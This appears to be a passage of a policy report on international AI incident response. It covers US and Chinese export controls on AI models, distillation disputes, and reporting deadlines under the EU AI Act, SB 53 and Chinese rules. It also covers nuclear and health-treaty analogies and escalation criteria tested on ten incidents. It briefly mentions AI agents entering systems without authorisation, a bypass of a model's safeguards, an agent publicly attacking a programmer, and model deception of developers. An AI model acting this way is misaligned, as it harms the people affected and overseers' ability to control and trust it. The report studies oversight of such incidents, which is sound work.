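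The chemical and biological weapons conventions are exceptions because they bind armies as well as factories. They can do this because they ban the weapons outright, so armies have little lawful activity to keep secret. Most governments regard military AI as lawful and want more of it, so an AI body is unlikely to be given similar authority over armies.

Exemptions of this kind work fairly well when the military object is separate from the civilian one. A failure in a fighter jet, for example, may have no bearing on airliners. But a defence ministry and a hospital could both run the same commercial AI model, with different instructions and safeguards. If the model exceeds its limits during a military exercise, the hospital has reason to want to know. A government could also misuse the exemption by declaring an embarrassing test to be defence work, and an outside body could not check the claim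 without seeing the material that the exemption protects.

One way to narrow the gap would be to let governments keep the mission, target and location secret but require them to report which model was involved and how it behaved. A rival would still learn which model the military uses and how it fails. Governments would probably accept such a duty only for models that are also on the civilian market, and perhaps only if the developer could send the report without naming its customer. The case for notification is stronger when civilians in another country are harmed, whoever ran the system, but that is also when a military would most want to keep the incident secret.

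### US controls on AI models

States have begun treating AI as a dual-use good without an international regime. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless those weights were published. According to Caixin's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), the department argued that sending advanced models abroad, even to allies, raised the risk that countries of concern such as China would obtain them. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

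A year later, on 12 June 2026, the same administration went further and ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the company saw no way to comply except to switch the models off for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note, describes the order as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

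The reasons for the directive came out piecemeal. Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the security concerns and that the process was neither transparent nor fair (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Reuters then obtained the Commerce Secretary's letter, which mentioned possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, 2026). Anthropic later said that the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned gradually, and Mythos 5 was cleared for US organisations.

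This was close to an incident response, though it took the form of an export order. After someone found a dangerous weakness, the government, acting alone, stopped foreign access within hours of its order reaching the company. But the government had not published the order when *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) examined it three days later, and an export order does not require the government to explain a danger to the countries it cuts off. A hospital or bank abroad that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access without learning whether the weakness had already affected its own systems.

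### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without needing access to the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The technique is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competitors.

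On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In October China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

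The two governments disagree about facts, such as how much distillation occurred and how much it helped. Developers have logs of the accounts that sent the questions, but an account may hide its real owner, and the logs do not show what happened to the answers. The governments also disagree about whether the conduct is wrong, which better forensics would not settle.

An incident response body would have to decide whether to accept distillation cases. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes violations of intellectual property rights, so a government could try to present distillation as an incident and demand an investigation. There is a good argument for excluding these cases, because they are mainly disputes over trade and technological advantage, and a new body that had to rule on them would probably lose the cooperation of either the United States or China. If a distilled model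 later caused harm, the body could handle that incident without deciding whether the distillation was legitimate.

### China's draft controls of October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Public comments were due by 15 November, and until final rules take effect, exporters must register before they transfer a listed technology. The commerce ministry's spokesperson described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xinhua, in Chinese).

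The draft controls some technologies by their function: it would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The ministry warned that "non-state actors" could use the malicious-code technology to attack critical infrastructure. Other controls depend on the training data or the customer. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), the rules would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban also covers agents that serve national defence, core government work and key information infrastructure.

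For large models in general, the draft relies on numbers. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine Southern Window, lists three tests, any one of which makes a model's core technology a restricted export:

- training with at least 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the abandoned US rule
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the world's ten most capable models

The ranking test is unusual, and it has an advantage over the others because a top-ten list moves with the field. A fixed computing threshold becomes less meaningful as the same amount of computing power yields more capability each year. But different rankings give different results. One of the separate tests for agents covers technology that lets at least 60 of them work together at once with set levels of speed and consistency. Far more than 60 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

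The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open releases or academic papers. Rong points out that DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten but is exempt because its weights are public, while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is covered because it is closed and has more than 2 trillion parameters. New open-source releases and computing centres that Chinese companies run abroad would get near-automatic licences. The ministry also promised easier exports for joint projects among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which slightly resembles the nuclear bargain.

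Access over the internet is also exempt, because the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines is an export, but letting the same customer query it through a website or app is not. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026), so the draft is milder than it might have been. But the American complaint about distillation is that capability leaks out through ordinary queries. The June order on Anthropic targeted foreign access itself, so the two largest AI powers disagree on what it means to export a model.

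### Export rules and incident evidence

Export controls can slow the spread of a technology, but they can also obstruct the response to an incident. Investigators may need the model to reproduce a fault, or technical details of how an agent found a weakness. Sending either abroad could count as an export. During the 18 days of the Anthropic order, an international team could not have tested Fable 5, even in California, because the order barred its foreign members from access. Under the Chinese draft, a company might need a licence to show a foreign government how its vulnerability-finding system worked.

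Wassenaar's members dealt with a small version of this problem after they added technology for "intrusion software" to their control list in 2013. Security researchers objected that the wording could stop them from sending details of a flaw to colleagues abroad, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. A comparable exemption for AI incidents would let developers share evidence with an incident response body without applying for a licence each time. China is not a member, so it would have to write an exemption into its own rules. The final version of its October draft would be an obvious place for it.

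## How governments would be notified

An exemption from export rules would let a developer send evidence of an incident abroad but would not require it to tell anyone. The developer would first have to report the incident to its own government, which would then have to notify the state that suffered the harm. Several laws now cover the developer's report, but no AI rule reliably covers notification between governments. By contrast, states have had a duty to warn each other of nuclear accidents since 1986 and of most dangerous disease outbreaks since 2007.

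### Deadlines for companies

In July 2025 Wei and Heim found that only China and the EU required reports of incidents with general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in China, the EU and the US. The EU has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The text of that duty is on artificialintelligenceact.eu under *Article 73*.

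| Rule | Time limit | Who receives the report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred | Applies, but to almost no systems until December 2027 |
| EU code of practice (most powerful general-purpose models) | 15 days; 10 after a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office | Voluntary code; the legal duty behind it has applied since August 2025 |
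| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency services office; for imminent risks, a suitable public authority | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | State authorities | Starts in early 2027 |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | No fixed number of hours | Chinese regulators | In force |
| China, network incident rules | 4 hours for most network operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Chinese cyberspace regulators or police | In force since 1 November 2025 |

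In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. They were due to apply that August, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation did not delay Article 73, which requires incident reporting and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 73 binds only the providers of high-risk systems, and it is doubtful that anyone legally is one until the definition applies. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* counted incident reporting among the delayed duties, which is probably right in practice. Even after the new dates, most systems already on the market will stay exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

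The duty for general-purpose models has not changed. It requires reports without undue delay, and the code of practice sets deadlines in days. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the duty. The European Commission issued a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office will also receive reports about high-risk systems when the same company makes both the system and its underlying model. The largest developers will therefore probably send most of their European reports to one office, which is simpler than dealing with up to 27 national authorities.

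China's 2023 measures mainly concern illegal content. The country's reporting rules for network incidents are much stricter, but they apply to whoever runs the affected network, so they do not require a developer to report that its agent broke into someone else's. Zhang and colleagues also describe official but non-binding guidelines from September 2025 for generative AI emergencies. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

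Article 73's fifteen-day deadline is a long time to leave a victim unaware of an intrusion, but OpenAI took almost twice as long in the Medicare case. The article also lets a provider send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

### What the affected state hears

Companies report to the authority that administers each rule, so under their home rules Californian and Chinese developers report to a domestic regulator. EU law also binds foreign companies that sell in the EU, so an American developer that sells there has to report to the AI Office in Brussels. If a high-risk system harms patients in a Spanish hospital, Article 73 generally requires the provider to report to the Spanish authorities, so the affected government hears about it directly.

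None of the rules in the table requires a regulator that receives a report to warn an affected state outside its own jurisdiction. Article 73 requires a member state's authority to inform the European Commission of a serious incident, but if a hospital in Australia is affected, no one has to inform the government there. SB 53 allows California's emergency services office to pass reports to the federal government and other state bodies, but creates no duty to tell a foreign government.

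Other countries could copy the EU and require reports from every developer that sells to their citizens. Australia may do so in 2027. This is the quickest solution for a country with a large market. A small country has less leverage because the developer could leave. A developer that had to report to 50 governments would also face 50 sets of deadlines during an emergency.

Rules for products on sale may also miss incidents during testing. The AI Act largely excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it might not cover an unreleased model like the one that entered the Medicare portal. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a stricter American rule with a similar gap. Before releasing a system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose,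 for example, an unacceptable risk of cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in it would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. This trigger is good because it catches near misses. But the proposal covers only publicly deployed systems, and both breaches in mid-2026 came from internal runs.

A common form would at least reduce the paperwork. The OECD's common reporting framework is the obvious candidate, and it covers details such as the harm, the economic sector, the data and the model. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the Commission wants its guidance on Article 73 to align with the framework. If other regulators aligned their guidance with it too, a government could forward a company's report abroad without rewriting it.

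The OECD framework is only a form, however, and does not set a deadline or oblige anyone to send the report to another country. It is also better suited to building a database than to responding to an emergency. A first notice of a break-in could cover only which systems the agent entered, when, and whether it took any passwords. The rest of the form could follow later.

### The 1986 nuclear convention

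On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later radiation alarms went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats asked about it. States adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (IAEA, 1986) five months later, and it took effect on 27 October 1986.

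Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state must notify when all of these conditions hold:

- The accident involves a listed facility or activity of the state, or of a person or company under its jurisdiction or control.
- Radioactive material escapes, or is likely to.
- The release has crossed a border or may do so, and could matter for radiological safety in another state.

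The list includes fuel plants, waste sites, transport and "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which covers naval reactors as well as power stations. A government has the duty even if a private company runs the plant.

After a nuclear accident, the state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that the release affects or may affect. The first notice gives the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then promptly send the information it has on the known or assumed cause, the character of the release, the weather, monitoring results and protective measures, and add to it later. It must also answer questions from affected states as far as reasonably practicable and keep a point of contact available at all hours. The IAEA passes the notice on to its members and to other states at risk.

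Reporting is voluntary for other accidents, including those with no likely effect abroad and those involving nuclear weapons, which are not on the list. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have declared that they would report weapons accidents anyway, but the convention does not require it.

Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the state where an accident happens is the first to judge whether it must notify others, and it also has the most reason to hide the accident. The convention sets no numerical threshold for when a release is large enough to matter abroad. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected traces of radioactive ruthenium. Later studies pointed to the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, but Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no state reported one under the convention. The levels in most of Europe were harmless,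 so Russia might have argued that it had no duty to report even if the material was its own. The convention does not give the IAEA a right to demand an answer. States can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins.

An AI agreement could borrow much of this text. The trigger could be an AI system gaining unauthorised access or acting outside its operator's limits, instead of a radioactive release. Identifying the affected states would be harder, though. A reactor's location is known, and the wind direction can be used to estimate roughly which states are at risk. In October, OpenAI was still searching its records for organisations that its agents had affected months earlier. If the home government had to warn only the affected states, the warnings would come too late in a case like this, so it would also need to notify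 a central body that could warn everyone.

### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations are binding rules administered by the World Health Organization (WHO). Before their revision in 2005, they required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. WHO asked China about rumours of an outbreak, and China confirmed it on 11 February 2003, almost three months after the first known case. Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. SARS killed nearly 800 people. The regulations had not required China to report the outbreak, because SARS was not on the list.

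The revised International Health Regulations cover any event that may become an international health emergency, whatever its origin. A state assesses events on its territory with a set of screening questions and must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Under an annex, states should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but Article 6, which contains the duty to notify, sets no deadline for the assessment. The United States, India, Russia and others proposed adding a 48-hour limit there (WHO, 2023). States left it out of the amendments they adopted in 2024, so a reluctant government can still delay notification by prolonging its assessment. The maximum reporting times in the EU's AI rules are better on this point because they run from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

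WHO does not have to wait for a government to come forward. It can act on press reports, informal information and reports from other countries, as WHO (2023) sets out in a presentation on the procedure. The steps are as follows:

1. WHO tells the state concerned what it has heard and asks for verification.
2. The state must reply within 24 hours and give whatever public health information it has.
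3. WHO offers to help assess the risk.
4. If the state refuses and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states.

The amendments changed the last step from saying that WHO "may" share the information to saying that it "should", as the marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows. The amended regulations applied to 182 of 196 states when they took effect in September 2025, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The United States is among the states that rejected the amendments.

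Another country can also start the process. If it finds evidence of a health risk abroad, such as a sick traveller, it must tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable.

The procedure has had mixed results. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It received information on 3 January, which was after the 24-hour limit but far quicker than the response to SARS. Even a prompt reply can be incomplete, and WHO has no power to enter a country to check it.

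For AI incidents, a right to request information may be more useful than a duty to report it. In the Hugging Face case, a central body could have sent the details to every government with a large developer and asked for an answer within a day. Each government would then have told its companies to search their logs. This would also help with open-weight models, whose makers may have nothing to report. The victim could start an inquiry without knowing whose model it was, though it might well end without an answer.

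### When silence pays

A government that knows of an incident has to decide whether to speak, and it will weigh more than its legal duty. Let B be the value of the help it receives after notifying, and C the cost of disclosure, such as embarrassment or foreign restrictions on its companies. Let p be the chance that others find out anyway, and D the cost of being caught concealing the incident. A government that notifies gets B − C. A government that stays silent expects to lose pD. It therefore gains by notifying when:

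B + pD > C

Suppose B = 2, D = 20 and C = 10. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The condition becomes 2 + 20p > 10, so p has to exceed 0.4. A government that puts the chance of discovery at 30 per cent does better by keeping quiet.

Parts of the nuclear and health rules can change this calculation. The changes below are also invented, and each row has a change to only one term.

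| Term | Treaty device | Example of a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, help received | WHO's offer to help assess an outbreak | From 2 to 6 | Threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2 |
| p, chance of discovery | WHO's use of unofficial reports | From 0.3 to 0.5 | Discovery chance passes the 0.4 threshold |
| D, cost of concealment | WHO's sharing of information when a state refuses help | From 20 to 40 | Threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2 |
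| C, cost of disclosure | Confidential treatment of information under the nuclear convention | From 10 to 6 | Threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2 |

A government that conceals an outbreak can face serious consequences if it is found out, as China did during SARS. In April 2003 a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than the government admitted. On 20 April the authorities raised the city's count from 37 to 339, and the health minister and the mayor lost their posts. Three days later, WHO advised travellers to avoid Beijing.

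If D was so high, it is puzzling that officials concealed the outbreak. They may have thought that nobody would find out. The people who first kept quiet were also likely not the ones who would bear the consequences. A local official who reports bad news takes the blame at once, while the damage from concealment comes later and falls mostly on the country. The formula's biggest weakness is probably that it treats a state as a single decision-maker. An AI agreement would have the same problem if, for instance, the agency that received a company's report had also approved the test that went wrong.

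South Africa reported the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus to WHO on 24 November 2021, quickly and with good data. Within days Britain, the EU, the United States and others had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that the restrictions punished it for its skill in detecting the variant. Dutch laboratories then found omicron in samples taken before the bans, so the variant had already reached the Netherlands when they began. WHO had advised against the bans, but the International Health Regulations leave states a good deal of room to impose their own measures.

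South Africa reported Omicron, but it had little chance of keeping the variant secret because Botswana and Hong Kong had found it too, so the case does not show that states will conceal the next variant. It shows that other governments largely determine C, and that a treaty that promises only confidentiality does little once the news is out. A government considering whether to report an AI incident might fear a similar reaction, such as a sudden ban on its companies' models. States could promise not to restrict a model solely because its home government reported a fault, unless they can point to a specific danger. They would probably break this promise in a serious emergency, but it might hold for smaller incidents and near misses, which would make up most of the reports.

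The chance of discovery is probably lower for AI than for radiation or disease. Others have to notice the incident and then trace it to the right country. If each step has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of discovery, p, is only 0.25, which is below the threshold in the example. Hugging Face noticed its intruders but could not tell whose they were, and Services Australia noticed nothing.

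More sources of information would raise p. Wei and Heim give an example from aviation, where air traffic staff supply 7 per cent of the wildlife strike reports in a US government database and add detail to another 7 per cent. For AI, such sources could include victims, cloud providers, employees of the developer and outside researchers such as Transluce.

Companies make a similar calculation before their governments do. Wei and Heim warn that the fear of fines can ruin a voluntary reporting system, and find that few systems serve both learning and punishment. To make disclosure less risky, the EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Australian government may have good grounds for considering criminal charges against OpenAI, which reported its own breach, but that possibility discourages other developers from reporting theirs. A sensible compromise is to punish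 late or missing reports heavily and treat a prompt one as a reason for leniency, without ruling out penalties for the conduct itself.

A duty to forward reports abroad could also lead a government to prefer weak reporting rules at home, or to quietly discourage companies from putting things in writing, because it cannot forward what it does not know. The health regulations partly address this by requiring states to build the capacity to detect outbreaks. An AI agreement could go further and have developers send the first notice to their own government and to an international contact point at the same time. Governments would resist this for anything close to national security, and might agree only if the international notice could be briefly delayed for review. If the delay had a fixed limit of, say, 24 hours, the affected state would still hear much sooner than Services Australia did.

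## Deciding which incidents need an international response

An incident response body would soon receive more notices than it could act on. Most AI incidents are small or local, and foreign governments do not need to hear about a chatbot that gives someone bad tax advice. Officials have to separate incidents into those that need action by several countries, those that need only a warning, and those that national authorities can handle alone. They have to do this early, when they know least, so they need questions they can answer from a first report. Public health and nuclear safety both have working procedures for this kind of triage.

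### Four questions for a disease outbreak

Under the International Health Regulations, officials assess a health event with Annex 2, a one-page flowchart. Four diseases skip the questions, because a single case is enough to require notification: smallpox, polio from wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. Officials put other events through the flowchart, including chemical and radiological ones, as the UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* explains. They answer four questions:

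1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A state must notify WHO if at least two of the answers are yes. If fewer are, the event is "Not notified at this stage" and officials reassess it when they learn more, according to the copy of the flowchart in *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, from Bahrain's Ministry of Health. Officials do not have to know the cause, and an unusual illness that has killed nobody still qualifies if it looks likely to spread. The main weakness is that "serious" and "significant" have no numerical thresholds, so two competent officials can answer differently.

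An event notified to WHO becomes a "public health emergency of international concern" only if WHO's Director-General decides that it is one. The term means an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO, 2023) explains that an Emergency Committee of experts informs this decision and that temporary recommendations to states can follow. The recommendations are not binding. The bar for notifying WHO is much lower than the bar for declaring an emergency, which is sensible because a notification has much less serious consequences than a declaration.

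A delay between the first report and an emergency declaration can be deadly. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, but WHO didn't declare an emergency until 8 August, by which time nearly 1,000 people had died. A review panel later called the delay unjustifiable and suggested an intermediate level of alert.

### A scale for nuclear events

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Ratings are based on harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radioactive material inside a plant, and the failure of safety systems. An event that hurt nobody can therefore still be rated, but no higher than level 3 if only safety systems failed.

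Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that the scale is a tool for informing the public. The legal duty to notify other states does not depend on the rating. Fukushima shows why this separation is useful. Japan rated the accident level 4 the day after the earthquake of March 2011, level 5 a week after it, and level 7 only after a month. If foreign help had depended on the final rating, it would have come far too late.

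An AI version of the scale might help the public, but it would have weaker foundations because AI harm has no unit comparable to a radiation dose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD account of discussions with people from the nuclear and aviation industries, warns against relying on the analogy with those industries, which use precise, probabilistic thresholds.

### Eight criteria for AI incidents

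The most detailed procedure for AI comes from Gomez and colleagues, who work with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, two AI policy groups. They began with 27 considerations and kept eight criteria. An assessor applies these in order and stops as soon as one decides the outcome. The assessor can "escalate" the incident to mobilise an international response, "alert" to provide information or support, or "discard" the incident and leave it to national authorities.

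1. Cause: the assessor decides whether an AI system played a part and records how confident that judgement is. If the evidence is unclear, the case stays open while others look into it.
2. Scope: some laws exclude military or national security systems, but this framework excludes nothing.
3. Immediate danger: the assessor escalates at once, without waiting for harm, if an AI system gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The same applies if someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.
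4. Pattern: the assessor looks for recent incidents with the same root cause and judges them together. The time window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar kind of deployment or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Severity: the assessor sorts the harm into ten categories, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and rates each from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Level 4 in any category means escalation.
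6. Spread: confirmed harm in two or more countries means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if stopping it requires action abroad or if nobody can undo it. Other spread across borders leads to an alert.
7. Irreversible harm: permanent damage inside one country means escalation if it has consequences for others.
8. Near miss: an event that would have reached level 4 leads to an alert if the same fault could affect other developers or countries. The assessor discards whatever remains.

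The framework leaves out intent because officials can rarely establish it during triage. This is one of its main strengths, since it lets a victim's government ask for help without accusing anyone and a home government agree to an escalation without admitting anything.

The most ambitious part of the framework is its treatment of irreversible harm. The assessor considers four layers: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring institutions and public trust. For each layer, D is the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer may fix the security flaw quickly, so D is near 0 for stopping the process. But the developer can't control the copy, so D is 1 for regaining control. The framework then sets D to 1 for the last two layers because both depend on control.

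The assessor starts with the highest value of D that the early reports allow. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it is worth keeping options open when damage may be permanent and better information is coming. This is a good argument for caution, but the value of D rarely changes the result, because the criterion only requires D to be above zero and almost any serious harm causes some damage that nobody can undo. In practice, the result depends on whether the damage matters to other countries, which the assessor has to judge without a number.

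The paper is also unclear about countries that cannot cope alone. The assessor has to consider whether the affected country has enough capacity, but the main procedure does not specify what follows from the answer. An appendix escalates cases where capacity is insufficient, while the discussion treats them as grounds for an alert. Escalation seems right when a country asks for help. Gomez and colleagues suggest that states report their capacity in advance, as they do to WHO each year, so that nobody has to guess it during an emergency.

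### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten documented incidents and on variants of them. Five were escalated, two led to alerts, and three led to neither.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Anthropic's coding agent by a group linked to the Chinese state | Escalate | Severity |
| Sexualised deepfakes of real people made with xAI's Grok | Escalate | Spread |
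| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Spread |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Severity, as a cluster |
| Russian disinformation planted for AI models to train on | Escalate | Severity, as a cluster |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
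| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | Cause |
| School shooting in British Columbia | Discard | Cause |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Scope |

The criteria worked best on single, severe events in which the AI system's role was clear, such as the espionage case. The near-miss criterion was also useful because it captured the Moltbook case, which would otherwise have been excluded. Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, but the company secured it within hours, so little harm followed.

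Of the three decisions to discard an incident, the one on the school shooting is easiest to defend. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the attacker and the company did not alert the police, but the AI system did not cause the attack. The other two decisions seem to break the framework's own rules. No evidence showed whether the suspect in the ricin plot had used AI, but assessors are supposed to keep unclear cases open. The Israeli systems were excluded because they were military, although the written criterion excludes no domain, and they would have been the most severe case in the set. Gomez and colleagues say that such cases may need a way to "refer out" to other bodies, which would be better than discarding them without telling anyone.

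The Grok case shows how uncertain the scoring is. The paper rates the combined harm at level 3 in one place and at level 4 to 5 in another. The discrepancy did not change the outcome, because regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations and the spread criterion applied anyway. But if the paper that sets out the framework can score one incident two ways, officials from rival governments will too. The scale also gives no extra weight to harm to children, who appeared in some of the images.

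The test is useful for finding faults in the framework but provides little evidence of its accuracy, because Gomez and colleagues judged the ten cases themselves and had no independent verdicts to compare with theirs. Half the cases escalated, but they chose the cases to cover a range of risks, so this does not mean that half of all reported incidents would escalate. The next step, which they recommend, is to have officials and developers work through cases, preferably in separate teams so that their answers can be compared.

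### Where existing thresholds fail

Current laws set thresholds for reporting incidents to domestic or EU authorities, but any international procedure will depend on what is reported under those laws. The table, based on the account by Gomez and colleagues, compares the two main AI laws with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms.

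| Law | What counts | Numbers | Adds up related incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | None, except that one death is enough | No |
| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its developer that materially increases such a risk | A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No |
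| DORA, "major" incident | Effect on a critical service, plus either a serious data breach or at least two of the numerical thresholds | Over 10% of clients, or over 100,000; over 24 hours; two or more EU states; over €100,000 in costs | Yes, over six months |

The financial thresholds in DORA and SB 53 differ by a factor of roughly ten thousand. DORA is meant to catch ordinary breakdowns, while SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes. A wide range of serious AI incidents falls between the two thresholds, and outside the EU many of those may go unreported.

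Gomez and colleagues find four faults in the design of these rules. One is that most apply only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury, and the developer may never learn that it did. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado warn that by the time harm is visible, it may be too late to intervene. This is the reason for the immediate-danger criterion.

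Both AI laws also judge each incident separately. At its peak Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, each of which might rate only level 2 or 3. Assessing incidents together is workable, since DORA already requires financial firms to check every month for failures with the same apparent cause. It is harder for AI because related incidents can involve several developers, who can't see each other's incidents the way a bank can see all its own failures. In the Russian influence campaign, intelligence analysts and journalists connected the incidents, sometimes years after they happened. The framework's windows of 30 to 90 days would have closed by then, and it has no way to reopen them.

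Some thresholds are impossible to measure in an emergency. An engineer on a night shift cannot judge whether an incident falls under the EU's category for "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which a court would need years to decide. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand. One might be the number of people whose medical data an agent opened. A company may still count in whatever way keeps it below the threshold, so officials would need the power to escalate a case that falls short.

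The remaining fault concerns harms that never stop. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Incidents usually begin and end, but this problem is continuous. The spread criterion would keep it permanently escalated, which is hardly different from ignoring it. Banks track the usual level of fraud losses and react when losses rise above it, and Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI. However, people may come to accept the usual level of harm simply because it is usual. Developers now in effect set their own baselines, using different definitions, so regulators would first need to agree on what to count.

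### The Hugging Face and Medicare cases

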